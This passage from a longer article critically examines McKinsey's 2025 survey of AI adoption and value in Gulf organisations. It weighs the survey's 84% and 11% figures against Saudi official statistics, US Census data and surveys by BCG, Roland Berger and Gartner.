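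McKinsey's advice covers a wider range of results than its earnings test. Alatovic and colleagues recommend that organisations judge AI projects by measures such as cost savings, extra revenue or the time a process takes. A hospital that uses AI to halve the wait for test results would succeed on process time, but it could easily not qualify as a value realizer.

An organisation can also pass the test with a change that leaves other people worse off. If a phone company replaces its call centre with a poor chatbot, customers spend longer trying to get help, but the company may save enough to pass, at least until they start to leave.

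### Why 7% and 11% are not a trend

In 2024, McKinsey found that 10 of its 140 Gulf respondents, or about 7%, worked for value realizers. It used a different definition for the 11% in 2025, so the higher figure doesn't show that more organisations were getting value from AI.

| Condition | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Generative AI only | Any AI |
| Models | The organisation's own, or public ones that it had significantly customised | No condition |
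| Extent of use | At least one business function | At least one function, and scaling or fully scaled |
| Share of earnings | More than 5% | "At least" 5% in the text, "more than" 5% in the chart note |

Some organisations would pass only the 2025 test. A bank that was scaling AI and earned 10% of its profit with the help of an older kind of fraud model would qualify in 2025 but not in 2024, because the model isn't generative. An advertising agency that gave all its staff an unmodified chatbot and credited it with 8% of earnings would also qualify only in 2025.

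Other organisations would pass only the 2024 test. An engineering firm might have customised a generative model with its own designs, used it in one department, and made 6% of its earnings from it. That would have been enough in 2024, but in 2025 the firm would also have had to be scaling AI across the organisation. This condition could have excluded some of the original ten, since McKinsey noted in 2024 that even the value realizers used generative AI in no more than two business functions.

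Counting every kind of AI and dropping the condition on models would tend to raise the share, while requiring scale would tend to lower it. Nothing published shows which effect was larger, so the true share of organisations earning at least 5% from AI could have risen, stayed the same or fallen between the two surveys. The gap also amounts to only about five organisations, which chance alone could explain.

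## Whom the percentages describe

Alatovic and colleagues first present the 11% as a share of respondents and later as a share of organisations. Readers can easily go one step further and conclude that 11% of Gulf firms get measurable value from AI. That conclusion rests on four assumptions:

- Respondents know how much of their organisation's earnings comes from AI.
- Each respondent speaks for a different organisation.
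- The people who answered resemble those who did not.
- The organisations in the survey resemble Gulf firms in general.

Apart from the respondents' seniority, little in the published results supports the assumption about earnings. McKinsey has not published how many respondents were unable to put a figure on AI's contribution. Its question about stages of use did include an "I don't know" option, and at most four of the 139 respondents chose it or skipped the question. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that about 10% to 11% of businesses answer that they do not know when the US Census Bureau asks whether they use AI at all. Gulf executives and directors may be better informed than the people who answer for American businesses, or less willing to admit that they don't know.

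The sector counts add up to 108 organisations using AI, and 110 respondents reported using it. Either almost every respondent came from a different organisation, or McKinsey counted each respondent as one organisation. If it did the latter, a chief executive and a director of the same bank could have been counted as two organisations. Alatovic and colleagues also don't explain which company a respondent who sits on several boards was supposed to describe.

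### The 13 respondents behind the 11%

McKinsey did not report the number of answers behind the 11%, but the figure probably represents about 13 respondents. Thirteen respondents from value realizers and 104 or 105 others, depending on the capability, answered the survey's question on organisational capabilities, and 13 out of 118 is 11.0%.

This is an inference, since one or two respondents from value realizers may have skipped the capability question, and 15 of all 139 respondents would also round to 11%.

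The 11% may be roughly a share of organisations that already use AI, not of all those surveyed. If 118 of the 139 respondents answered the capability question, 21 did not. On the question about business functions, 21 of the 131 people who answered reported no AI use. The match could be a coincidence, but McKinsey may have put the capability question only to people who had not ruled out using AI. If so, and if the 11% is 13 out of 118, the share of all 139 respondents would be about 9%.

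Taken at face value, 13 out of 118 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 18%. If the true share were 18%, random samples of 118 would contain 21 value realizers on average, and only about one sample in 40 would contain 13 or fewer. The 84% figure is proportionally more precise, with an interval of about 77% to 89%.

Both intervals allow only for chance, so the uncertainty is at least as large as they show when a sample is not random. Suppose that a survey invites 1,000 organisations, of which 60 (6%) are value realizers. Executives with an AI success to report are keener to take part, so one in five value realizers answers, compared with one in ten of the other organisations. The survey gets 12 answers from value realizers and 94 from the others, and reports a share of 11%, nearly double the true figure. Inviting ten times as many organisations in the same way would narrow the interval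 but leave it centred on 11%.

### Who was likely to answer

Alatovic and colleagues do not state how they found their respondents, how many people they invited or how large the organisations were. They name the six countries but not how many respondents came from each, and they do not mention weighting, the usual way to correct a sample that contains too many organisations of one kind. If the GCC Board Directors Institute had invited all of its more than 4,500 members, the 139 answers would mean a response rate of about 3%. But the invitations may have gone to a shorter list, or to McKinsey's own contacts.

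A low response rate is not unusual. Each round of the Census Bureau's survey goes to about 200,000 American businesses and gets about 20,000 replies. But the Bureau chooses those businesses itself, and Allen shows that the replies come from small and large firms in roughly their true proportions. Nobody outside McKinsey and the institute can check this for the Gulf survey.

People connected to a board institute probably work for organisations with formal boards, professional management and money for training. Such organisations are likely to be larger than average and to have adopted AI earlier, which would raise the 84%. The effect on the 11% is less clear. Large organisations are more likely to have scaled AI, but some, like the oil producers, earn so much that 5% of their earnings is a very large amount to gain from it.

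The respondents' seniority probably raises both figures. Allen suggests that senior leaders may now feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, whereas firms may have under-reported it soon after generative AI became popular because they worried about security. Allen also cites research in which senior leaders expected larger productivity gains from AI than workers did. The same optimism could inflate Gulf executives' guesses about earnings. In a survey about AI, respondents seem more likely to claim too much than too little, though some may have overlooked AI that their organisations use.

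McKinsey has a commercial interest in finding a gap between use and value, which could have affected how it defined and presented value more than what respondents answered. But it disclosed the limits of self-report and published enough counts for outsiders to work out how few answers lie behind the result. A figure as low as 11% is also unflattering to the executives and directors McKinsey hopes to have as clients. When the firm applied a similar 5% test in its worldwide survey, an even smaller share passed (6%), so the test doesn't seem designed to make the Gulf look bad.

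I doubt the sponsor's interest changed the 11% much, given the published definition. A larger gap is that the warning about self-report covers only what respondents said and doesn't address whether they were typical.

### What Saudi official statistics show

Saudi Arabia's General Authority for Statistics (GASTAT) asks businesses about AI every year, and its figure for use is far below McKinsey's. In 2025, 33.1% of Saudi establishments used AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025* (2026). The 2024 figure was 27.6%, according to the newspaper's *Saudi businesses step up AI use as adoption reaches 27.6%* (2025). The rise was therefore 5.5 percentage points, which Arab News describes as 20% because it measures the increase relative to the 2024 figure.

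GASTAT's sample is much larger. The agency selected 47,893 establishments for the 2024 edition, according to its *Methodology and Quality Report for ICT Access and Usage Statistics for Establishments* (2026). It included every establishment with 50 or more employees and a random selection of smaller ones, down to those with a single employee. Interviewers collected the answers by telephone or in person.

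Such a sample contains far too many large businesses, so GASTAT weights the answers. If it interviews one in 20 corner shops of a certain type, each shop interviewed counts as 20. It then adjusts the weights for businesses that didn't respond. McKinsey would have needed a similar list of Gulf organisations, with their sizes and sectors, to turn its 139 answers into an estimate for the region.

One might suspect that GASTAT simply asks a stricter question, but in some respects it is looser than McKinsey's. GASTAT's *Survey of ICT Access and Use by Establishments 2024* asks whether the establishment used AI during the year for any of seven purposes:

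- marketing or sales
- production or service operations
- business administration
- logistics
- information security
- accounting or finance
- research and development

The questionnaire does not require regular use of AI. Its examples of AI include chatbots, translation software and face recognition, and under business administration it mentions virtual assistants that draft documents. A company that had used a chatbot to draft a few letters could therefore answer yes.

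Other details of the Saudi survey could lower its figure. The question on AI comes near the end of an interview of about 20 minutes, when a tired respondent may answer no seven times to finish sooner. GASTAT also counts establishments, which can include branches of a larger company, and a branch manager may not know what head office does with AI. Calculating the share only among establishments that use the internet raises the figure slightly, but 98.1% had internet access in 2025, so adding the rest would lower the 33.1% by less than a point.

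The mix of sectors cannot explain the difference either. The highest Saudi figure was 61.1%, for information and communications, followed by 52.9% in finance and insurance and 51% in education. Even if all of McKinsey's respondents had come from Saudi information and communications businesses, we would expect only about 61% of them to use AI, based on the official figures. The gap is more likely due to the size of the organisations, the seniority of the people who answered, and their interest in the subject.

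The Saudi figure also makes it hard to believe that 11% of Gulf firms are value realizers. If 33.1% of Saudi establishments use AI, one in three of those users would have to be a value realizer to reach 11% of all establishments. In McKinsey's survey, about one in eight AI users was a value realizer. Applying that proportion to the Saudi figure gives about 4%, well below the lower end of the confidence interval. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows whether ordinary Saudi users of AI turn it into profit as often as McKinsey's respondents reported.

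Saudi Arabia is also only one of the six countries, and official surveys elsewhere do not always cover firms. In May 2026, Oman's National Centre for Statistics and Information surveyed citizens aged 18 and above about AI in their daily lives, according to the Oman Observer's *NCSI launches AI opinion survey in Oman*.

### The same gap in the United States

American figures differ in much the same way, and researchers have studied the reasons more closely. In McKinsey's worldwide survey of mid-2025, 88% of respondents said their organisations used AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that, according to the Census Bureau, 25.0% of US establishments used AI in December 2026, up from about 18% a year earlier.

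| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, Gulf, 2025 | 131 senior executives and directors | Regular use in at least one function | 84% |
| GASTAT, Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Establishments of all sizes | Any use during the year for a listed purpose | 33% |
| McKinsey, worldwide, 2025 | 1,993 people at all levels | Regular use in at least one function | 88% |
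| Census Bureau, US, late 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | Use in any function in the past two weeks | 25% |

McKinsey's worldwide respondents are not typical of businesses either. In the 2026 edition, 36% worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. In the United States, only 0.9% of firms have 250 or more employees. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's contribution to global GDP, but this weighting does not correct for company size.

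Firm size matters so much because most firms are small, but most people work for large ones. In a group of 100 firms, 99 might have ten employees each and one might have 1,000. If the large firm and 17 of the small ones use AI, then 18% of firms use it, but 59% of employees work for a firm that does. A headline about "organisations" could refer to either figure.

Allen compares two real surveys that show a similar contrast. The Census Bureau found that about 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta sends to executives, found that firms employing 78% of the workforce used it. Allen attributes most of the difference to the types of firm in each sample and to the weighting by employment.

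U.S. Census Bureau figures suggest that other causes matter more than firm size. In *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and under 20% of those with four or fewer. However these groups are weighted, their average can't exceed 37%. The largest firms in the top group may use AI more, but much of the gap to 78% must come from who answers and how they understand the question.

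A change in the Census survey shows how much a question's wording can affect reported AI use. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", then about AI in "any business function". The share of manufacturers reporting AI use more than doubled, rising by 7.5 percentage points, and the share in professional services rose by 10.6 points. Allen adds that some businesses may still think the question is about substantial use, because the survey asked about that for years.

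The American comparison suggests that 84% could reasonably describe AI use in large Gulf organisations as their leaders see it, but it is a poor estimate for all Gulf firms.

### Small Gulf firms

Small and medium-sized businesses make up 94% of businesses in the United Arab Emirates, according to Ministry of Economy figures that Sameh (2026) cites in *Trust in AI*. The available evidence on how they use AI is limited. Sameh, the chief marketing officer of the technology vendor Fortis, draws on the company's research with merchants but does not say how many took part.

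Those merchants had started using ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on their own initiative, mostly for marketing. They used them to write social media captions and come up with campaign ideas and product names. Some asked for advice on pricing a new item or a bundle, and a few tried making product images. None had explored AI for analysing or forecasting sales. Sameh points out that a general chatbot has no information about how a business is doing unless someone connects it to the sales data, and the merchants most wanted a quick answer about how the day was going.

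A café whose owner writes captions with a chatbot every week would count as using AI under McKinsey's question. If many small firms do the same, the share of Gulf firms using AI may be higher than official surveys suggest, especially where owners don't think of a chatbot as something "the establishment" uses.

Sameh also cites a 2025 study with 315 respondents from small and medium-sized hospitality businesses in the Emirates. Support from top management, pressure from competitors and government regulation predicted the intention to adopt AI better than its perceived usefulness did. The study measured intention and not how many businesses use AI, so it has no figure to compare with the 84%.

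Including small firms would probably lower the 11% as well, because fewer of them use AI. But the earnings test is easier for a small firm to pass. A restaurant that makes $40,000 a year and uses AI to write its captions, instead of paying a freelancer $2,500, could attribute about 6% of its earnings to AI. It would be a value realizer if the owner also judged that AI had spread as far through the business as it could.

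## How the result compares with other surveys

McKinsey asks similar questions in its worldwide surveys, which makes it possible to check whether Gulf organisations are unusually bad at turning AI into profit. The 2025 edition is the fairer comparison because it ran from 25 June to 29 July 2025, just before the Gulf survey. Singla and colleagues surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries, 38% of whom worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion.

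For the 2026 edition, Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries online between 4 May and 8 June. The worldwide surveys are open to people at all levels, but most respondents are fairly senior, as in the Gulf survey. In 2026, 72% of the 1,490 people who answered a question about their own use of AI at work were executives or senior managers.

Because McKinsey weights the worldwide answers by GDP, they mostly describe large economies, and any respondents from the Gulf have little effect on them.

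| Measure | Gulf, 2025 | World, 2025 | World, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI in at least one function | 84% | 88% | 89% |
| Scaling or fully scaled, among organisations using AI | about 36% | 38% | 44% |
| Credits AI with some effect on EBIT | no figure | 39% | 37% |
| Value realizers (Gulf) or AI high performers (world) | 11% | 6% | 6% |

### Use and scale

The share of organisations using AI in 2025 was four percentage points lower in the Gulf than worldwide. If both surveys had used random samples and the true shares were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. A different mix of industries could also explain the gap. In the 2025 worldwide survey, the share using AI ranged from 83% to 96% across industries, so a sample with more respondents from industries where AI use is less common would come out a few points lower.

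The figures for at least early use of AI agents are just as close, at 60% in the Gulf and 62% worldwide.

The Gulf figure for scaling is about two points below the worldwide one when both are calculated on the same base. The published figures, 31% in the Gulf and 38% worldwide, are further apart because the first is a share of all respondents, including the 15% whose organisations did not use AI, and the second is a share of AI users only. Leaving out the Gulf's non-users raises its figure to about 36% (31 divided by 85). (Dividing by the 84% from the separate question on business functions gives the 37% mentioned earlier.) Including non-users in the worldwide figure instead lowers it to about 33%. The Gulf figure for AI users is based on only about 115 respondents and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 28% to 46%, so these surveys can't show which is ahead.

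Comparing the Gulf's 31% with the newest worldwide figure, 44%, can make the Gulf look much worse. Of that 13-point gap, about five points come from counting non-users in only one of the two figures and six from the extra year that the worldwide respondents had to extend their use of AI. Without a newer Gulf edition, McKinsey's surveys can't show whether the region kept pace.

McKinsey sometimes mixes up the two bases. Its short summary of the 2025 results describes the 7% that had fully scaled AI as a share of respondents, but the chart in the full report shows it as a share of organisations using AI. As a share of everyone surveyed, it would be about 6%.

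Company size is a more serious problem for the comparison. In 2025, nearly half of worldwide respondents from companies with more than $5 billion in revenue reported scaling AI, compared with 29% of those from companies with less than $100 million. These are shares of all respondents, like the Gulf's 31%. That 31% would be a poor result if the Gulf respondents came mostly from very large companies, but slightly better than average if they came mostly from small ones. Since their size is unknown, Gulf organisations could be ahead of or behind companies of similar size elsewhere, even though the overall figures are similar.

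The 2026 survey also shows that people interpret "scaling" loosely. Some 47% of all respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, but only about 39% said they were scaling AI overall (44% of the 89% that used it). At least some respondents must therefore have considered their organisation's AI to be at the pilot or experimental stage even though the organisation was scaling chatbots. Gulf executives may or may not have made the same distinction.

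### Value

The Gulf appears to do nearly twice as well as the world at getting value from AI, with 11% of organisations doing so against 6% globally. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the true Gulf share were 6%, a random sample of 118 organisations would include 13 or more that get value from AI only about once in 40 tries.

The difference in definitions matters more. An AI high performer, the worldwide category, must attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and describe AI's value as "significant". Unlike a value realizer, it does not have to be scaling AI. McKinsey's *AI transformers versus tinkerers* leaves out the "significant" condition when it defines high performers, which makes the two categories look more alike than they are.

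A company can belong to either category without belonging to the other. A logistics company that is scaling AI and credits it with 6% of earnings, but considers the value modest, would be a value realizer but not a high performer. The currency dealer in the earlier example, whose pilot brought in 8% of its earnings, would not be a value realizer, but it would be a high performer if its respondent called that value significant.

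The worldwide results give a rough idea of what the Gulf definition would produce elsewhere. In 2025, 39% of respondents attributed some EBIT to AI, and most of those put it below 5%. So fewer than 20% of all respondents reported 5% or more, and at least 6% did, because all high performers meet that threshold.

Applying the Gulf survey's condition on scale would then remove some organisations, but probably few of the high performers, since 77% of them were scaling chatbots alone in 2026. The worldwide share of value realizers could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to nearly 20%, and the Gulf's 11% falls well inside that range.

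It is also unclear which respondents the percentages are based on. The 109 high performers in 2025 were 5.5% of all 1,993 respondents and 6.2% of the 1,753 whose organisations used AI. The 92 in 2026 were 5.4% and 6.0%, respectively. McKinsey describes the 6% as a share of all respondents, and the GDP weighting may explain why it is slightly higher than the unweighted share. The choice of base matters more for the Gulf, where it could lower the 11% to about 9%.

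These surveys don't support the claim that the Gulf does worse than the rest of the world. The Gulf and global figures for use and scale are too close to rank. The figures for value measure different things, so the Gulf's 11% against the global 6% isn't evidence that Gulf organisations do better either. The surveys do show that many more organisations worldwide use AI than credit it with 5% of profit. By mid-2026 more organisations were scaling AI, but the share of high performers had not changed.

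### Other surveys of the Gulf

BCG, one of McKinsey's main competitors, used the same measure in the Gulf and elsewhere, which makes its comparison easier to interpret. *Unlocking Potential* (Mourtada, Littig and colleagues, January 2026) classed 39% of Gulf organisations as "AI Leaders", compared with 40% worldwide. The report was based on 196 organisations in Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, too few for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

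The Gulf also seems to have been catching up. The share of organisations at the lower of BCG's two leading levels rose by 14 percentage points in a year, compared with eight points worldwide. However, BCG's sample left out Bahrain, Kuwait and Oman. If organisations in those countries are less advanced, a figure for all six Gulf countries would be lower.

*AI across the Gulf*, published by the consultancy Roland Berger in February 2026, did cover all six. Half of the organisations had a documented AI strategy and another 29% were developing one. The total of 79% is close to McKinsey's 84%, but it counts organisations with plans for AI, while McKinsey's figure counts those using it. A company can have a strategy before it uses any AI, and its marketing team can use a chatbot without a strategy.

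The same survey found that 85% of organisations expected their AI budgets to rise over the next year, including 89% in both Saudi Arabia and the Emirates. Smaller majorities expected this in Kuwait and Oman, and a far smaller share did in Bahrain. McKinsey's Gulf survey had found a similar 89%, but only 60% of respondents to its 2026 worldwide survey expected their organisations to invest more in AI. This is the one measure on which the Gulf appears far ahead, but the difference could depend on who answered. In an international survey by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, 85% of functional leaders planned to spend more.

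In July 2026 Roland Berger published results for the Gulf's public sector that are hard to reconcile with McKinsey's. In its survey, 32% of respondents reported AI as fully scaled, 54% said scaling was under way, and 12% reported stalled initiatives. In total, 86% were scaling AI or had fully scaled it, compared with 31% in McKinsey's survey of all sectors.

Gulf governments may well be ahead of companies. BCG ranked the public sector second of the industries it studied in the region, behind technology, media and telecoms. But the three answers in Roland Berger's survey add up to 98%, which leaves only 2% for organisations that were experimenting, running a first pilot or not using AI at all. Either the question didn't offer those answers, in which case a ministry in its first pilot might have chosen "scaling under way" as the closest option, or Roland Berger mainly asked organisations that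 already had a programme to scale. Roland Berger published both sets of results without a sample size, so readers can't tell how precise the percentages are.

Two reports on the Emirates appeared in August 2026, when the 84% and 11% figures were circulating again. TradeArabia's *UAE firms' AI spending up, but execution gaps emerge* (2026) described a study that found a major gap between what organisations spent on AI and what they carried out. Six days later, *UAE among 'most ambitious' AI markets, new report highlights* (Combs, 2026) covered a global survey in which more than half of Emirati organisations had introduced AI agents. "Introduced" could cover anything from a trial to full deployment, so the figure is as ambiguous as McKinsey's 60% for the Gulf.

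A month later, the Emirati government's AI Office and Amazon Web Services released a study that put AI adoption among companies in the country at 72%, according to Al Bayan's *36 % نمو تبني المؤسسات للذكاء الاصطناعي في الإمارات سنوياً* (2026). The newspaper's headline gives annual growth of 36%. If that is relative to the previous year, adoption was about 53% a year earlier. The 72% is far above the official Saudi figure of 33% and somewhat below McKinsey's 84%. Amazon Web Services sells the computing power that companies use to run AI, so it benefits if adoption appears to be rapid.

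In October 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain & Company also found a wide gap between ambition and adoption, according to MEED's *AI could unlock $1tn for Mena by 2030* (2026). Their report covers the Middle East and North Africa, which includes much poorer countries than the Gulf states. MEED adds that Gulf organisations were piloting AI tools in banking, energy and government, which fits McKinsey's finding that many had not got beyond pilots. But a gap between ambition and adoption can exist without a gap between adoption and profit, for example in a country where few firms use AI but all of those that do profit from it.

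### How 39% can be leaders and 11% value realizers

BCG's figure for AI Leaders and McKinsey's 11% can both be right because the two firms use different definitions. The figures may seem to conflict because BCG describes its AI Leaders as "consistently unlocking measurable business impact", and press reports used nearly the same words for McKinsey's 11%.

| Category | Scale | Profit | Other condition | Share |
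|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value realizer (Gulf) | Scaling or fully scaled | About 5% or more of earnings from AI | None | 11% |
| AI high performer (world) | No condition | At least 5% of EBIT from AI | Value is "significant" | 6% |
| AI Leader (three Gulf countries) | Part of a broader maturity rating | No threshold | Top two of four maturity levels | 39% |

BCG assessed each organisation on 41 capabilities in digital technology and AI, then placed it at one of four levels, called Stagnating, Emerging, Scaling and Future-built. Organisations at the top two levels are Leaders. They qualify by being good at things such as strategy, data and operations, and don't have to make a minimum profit from AI. The closest McKinsey figure is therefore the 31% that were scaling or had fully scaled AI. The remaining eight-point gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the two firms also surveyed different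 countries and asked different questions.

Suppose a telecoms company has good data systems and uses AI in most departments, but attributes only 2% of its earnings to AI. BCG could class it as a Leader, but McKinsey would not count it as a value realizer. A ministry could also be a Leader, but it has no earnings, so it could not pass McKinsey's test. This difference probably matters quite a lot, because BCG rates the Gulf's public sector highly.

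Conversely, the advertising agency in the earlier example, which credited a chatbot with 8% of its earnings, could be a value realizer while scoring badly on most of BCG's capabilities.

The mix of sectors may also contribute to the difference between the two results. BCG rated only 25% of Gulf energy organisations as Leaders, and the same share of consumer goods organisations. In McKinsey's survey, more AI users came from the broad group of industry, energy and infrastructure than from any other group, so its sample may have contained more organisations of the kind BCG rates as less mature.

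One of BCG's findings is harder to reconcile with the 11%. Mourtada and colleagues report that Gulf Leaders cut costs by 2.6 percentage points more than organisations in the bottom two levels, and increased revenue by 2.2 points more. For a company with sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million, cutting costs by a further 2.6% would save about $2.3 million, or 23% of its original $10 million profit. That is far above McKinsey's threshold. If every Leader had gained that much from AI, we would expect many more than 11% of organisations to be value realizers.

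But these are differences between group averages, and a few very successful organisations can raise an average. If 11 of 39 Leaders cut their costs by nine points more than the laggards and the other 28 had no advantage, the average advantage would still be about 2.5 points. Leaders may also be better managed in general, and so would have cut costs faster even without AI. BCG's comparison can't rule out either possibility.

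### Gartner's stricter tests

Several Gartner figures look even less favourable than McKinsey's. In October 2025, soon after the Gulf fieldwork, Gartner (2025) reported that 88% of human resources leaders said their organisations had not realised significant business value from AI tools. That leaves at most 12% who said they had, which is close to the Gulf's 11%. The match is probably a coincidence, because Gartner asked heads of human resources for a general judgement and set no minimum for the scale of AI use or its effect on earnings.

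Gartner found that only 22% of organisations had successfully scaled AI across multiple business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach. According to IT-Online, the survey ran from January to April 2026 and had 1,303 respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $50 million. McKinsey's worldwide survey, which began in May, put the share that were scaling AI at 44% of AI users. Both figures can easily be right, because McKinsey counts any organisation whose deployment is growing, while Gartner's wording implies that the organisation has already succeeded in more than one unit. The Gulf's 31% would very likely also be lower on Gartner's test.

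The lowest figure is a more recent one from Gartner. Kelly's *Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point* (2026) reports that only 3% of organisations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains from AI, and that more than a third of AI projects had gone over budget. Gartner presented the 3% figure at a conference for human resources leaders in Orlando, according to TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026).

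This test is stricter than McKinsey's in two ways. It counts only savings from higher productivity, so if a bank uses AI to win new customers, the extra revenue is left out. It also compares the savings with what the organisation wanted, and many organisations may have wanted large savings. In *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*, Moore (2026) describes the 3% as having met their goals for productivity and savings, which could mean two separate targets.

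Gartner's figure partly reflects how much organisations expected from AI, so the 3% who passed its test are not simply the most successful part of a group like McKinsey's 11%. A company that hoped to cut costs by 20% but cut them by only 10% would fail, even if the saving doubled its profit. A company that saved the $50,000 it hoped to save on translation would pass, even with a gain too small to notice in its accounts.

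## Whether missing capabilities explain the low figure

McKinsey attributes the low share of value realizers to missing capabilities. The argument that Alatovic and colleagues make has four steps:

1. Most organisations that are not value realizers already have leaders who support AI and a funded plan for using it.
2. Fewer than half have the staff, technology and change management needed to carry out such a plan.
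3. Nearly all value realizers have these things.
4. Building these capabilities would therefore help other organisations get value from AI.

The evidence for the first three steps comes from four statements that respondents could agree or disagree with. The table shows the answers of respondents whose organisations were not value realizers.

| Capability | What the statement described | Agreed | Approximate answers |
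|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic alignment | Senior leaders committed to a clear, well-funded list of AI projects | 72% | 75 of 104 |
| Talent and operating model | A plan for recruiting, keeping and training people, and a way of organising them to put AI into wide use | 43% | 45 of 104 |
| Change management | A clear strategy for adopting and scaling AI, with support from senior leaders | 41% | 43 of 105 |
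| Technology and data | Systems that can grow, reusable code and well-organised data | 37% | 39 of 105 |

Of the 13 respondents from value realizers, 11 said their organisations were strong in each of the last three areas.

The 72% may be too high because the respondents were senior executives and directors, many of whom were rating their own commitment. McKinsey did not publish the matching figure for value realizers, so we can't tell whether their leaders were more committed. In the 2026 worldwide survey, AI high performers were twice as likely as others to report that their senior leaders showed commitment to AI. Some of the Gulf gap that McKinsey attributes to poor delivery could therefore be due to leadership.

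### What the capabilities involve

Nearly all the organisations in the Gulf survey had hired AI staff in the past year, so hiring specialists is not enough. An operating model determines whom those specialists work for and who chooses their projects. McKinsey favours a central AI team whose members join small project groups with staff from the department that will use the tool. For example, two engineers might spend three months with a bank's lending department and then move to its fraud department, while the lending managers stay responsible for the lending tool's results.

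McKinsey recommends building technology from separate components that a company can replace one at a time, and writing code that several projects can reuse. Data may need more work. For example, a hospital group that lists the same patient under different numbers in three systems has to match the records before an AI tool can use them reliably. This can be expensive, and an executive at a Gulf conglomerate told McKinsey that many firms lack the capital for the equipment and infrastructure AI requires. Some organisations put off the data problem by starting with tasks that need few old records, such as scheduling job interviews.

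Alatovic and colleagues also write that 53% of respondents considered inaccurate output one of the most significant barriers to adopting AI. But respondents were asked which risks were relevant to adopting generative AI, so they could tick inaccuracy even if it had never delayed a project.

Change management aims to overcome resistance to change, which McKinsey's interviewees repeatedly named as the main barrier. The co-founder of a Gulf consultancy said people believe their current processes are the best, and advised presenting AI as a way to reduce hours rather than a threat. But staff may have good reason to feel threatened. In the 2026 worldwide survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 39% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year, although only 14% reported that it had done so in the previous year.

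Many pilots also start without a measure of success, and nobody checks whether staff are using the tool. A call centre could avoid this by setting a target, such as cutting the average call from six minutes to five, and counting how many employees use the AI assistant each week. If calls stay at six minutes, the manager can tell whether staff are ignoring the assistant or using it without saving time.

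Workflow redesign means changing the order of tasks, or who does them, to use AI. Suppose a company's legal department drafts 20 contracts a week and its lawyers can review 20. An AI tool doubles the number of drafts to 40, but the lawyers still review only 20, so the company signs no more contracts than before and the backlog grows by 20 a week. To benefit, the company has to change the review too, for instance by having lawyers read only the clauses that differ from an approved template. *Queue & AI* (2026) describes the same problem in software development, where AI has made code quick to produce and checking it now limits the pace.

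McKinsey's interviewees suggested that this kind of redesign was still at an early stage in the Gulf.

### How far the Gulf survey supports the argument

The difference between value realizers and other organisations is probably not due to chance. Eleven of the 13 value realizers (85%) reported a strong talent and operating model, compared with 43% of other respondents. The 95% confidence interval for value realizers is roughly 58% to 96%, which doesn't overlap with the interval for other respondents because that one ends at 53%.

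The gap may be even larger than it looks. At most 37% of the other organisations can have been strong in all three areas, because only 37% were strong in technology and data. Alatovic and colleagues write elsewhere that all but one of the value realizers had strong change management, which would be 12 of 13. This is consistent with 11 being strong in all three areas if one more was strong in change management but not in both of the others.

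But most organisations with any one of these capabilities were still not value realizers. About 55 respondents reported strong change management, and only 12 of them, or about 22%, came from value realizers. Even if the link were entirely causal and every organisation acquired equally strong change management, the share of value realizers would rise only from 11% to about 22%. Acquiring all three capabilities might help more, but McKinsey didn't publish how many of the organisations that weren't value realizers had all three.

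The comparison also mixes scale with value, because every value realizer had at least begun to scale AI and most of the other organisations had not. About 29 of the roughly 42 organisations that were scaling AI did not pass the earnings test.

All 29 could be among the 43 who reported strong change management. Change management would then be at least as common in scaling organisations that failed the earnings test as in those that passed it. It might help organisations get beyond pilots, but it would not explain why some of them then make more money from AI than others. It is also possible that none of the 29 had strong change management, which would then separate the two groups almost perfectly. McKinsey could settle this by publishing the answers of scaling organisations separately.

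Some of the link between capabilities and scale comes from the survey's wording. An organisation with a "clearly defined adoption and scaling strategy" that has integrated AI into various parts of the business is, almost by definition, scaling AI. The statement on talent also refers to implementing AI "at scale". This overlap can't explain the whole link, because the statement on technology and data describes systems and records rather than how widely the organisation uses AI, and the gap there is just as wide.

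### What else could produce the pattern

Each respondent rated both the organisation's capabilities and its results. An executive whose AI project was profitable may rate the planning, data and training more highly than one whose project failed, even if the two companies prepared in the same way.

Success can also come before the capabilities. For example, a small team at a bank might build a fraud model that saves $3 million a year, persuading the board to pay for a central AI team and a new data platform. A survey the following year would show both strong capabilities and high value, although the value came first.

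Alternatively, good management may produce both the capabilities and the measurable value. A well-run retailer probably has tidy stock records and trained staff, and would probably choose sensible AI projects too. A badly run competitor that bought the same data platform might gain very little from it.

There is some evidence that companies which adopt AI differ from others beforehand. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) compares listed companies that adopted OpenAI's product for businesses with other listed companies. The adopters had more accumulated spending per employee on research, software and administration. In two of the three main comparisons, they also had higher revenue per employee in the year before they adopted it. These comparisons only cover who buys AI, but the same differences could easily affect who profits from it.

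### The same pattern in larger surveys

McKinsey can reply that the pattern also appears beyond the 13 respondents. Tinkoff and colleagues compared 92 high performers in the 2026 worldwide survey with 1,429 other respondents whose organisations used AI. Nearly three-quarters of the high performers had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with one-quarter of the others. High performers were also twice as likely to have defined processes for measuring AI's impact.

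These groups are large enough that chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the difference in redesign. The other explanations remain possible, because the worldwide survey also had the same person report both practices and results.

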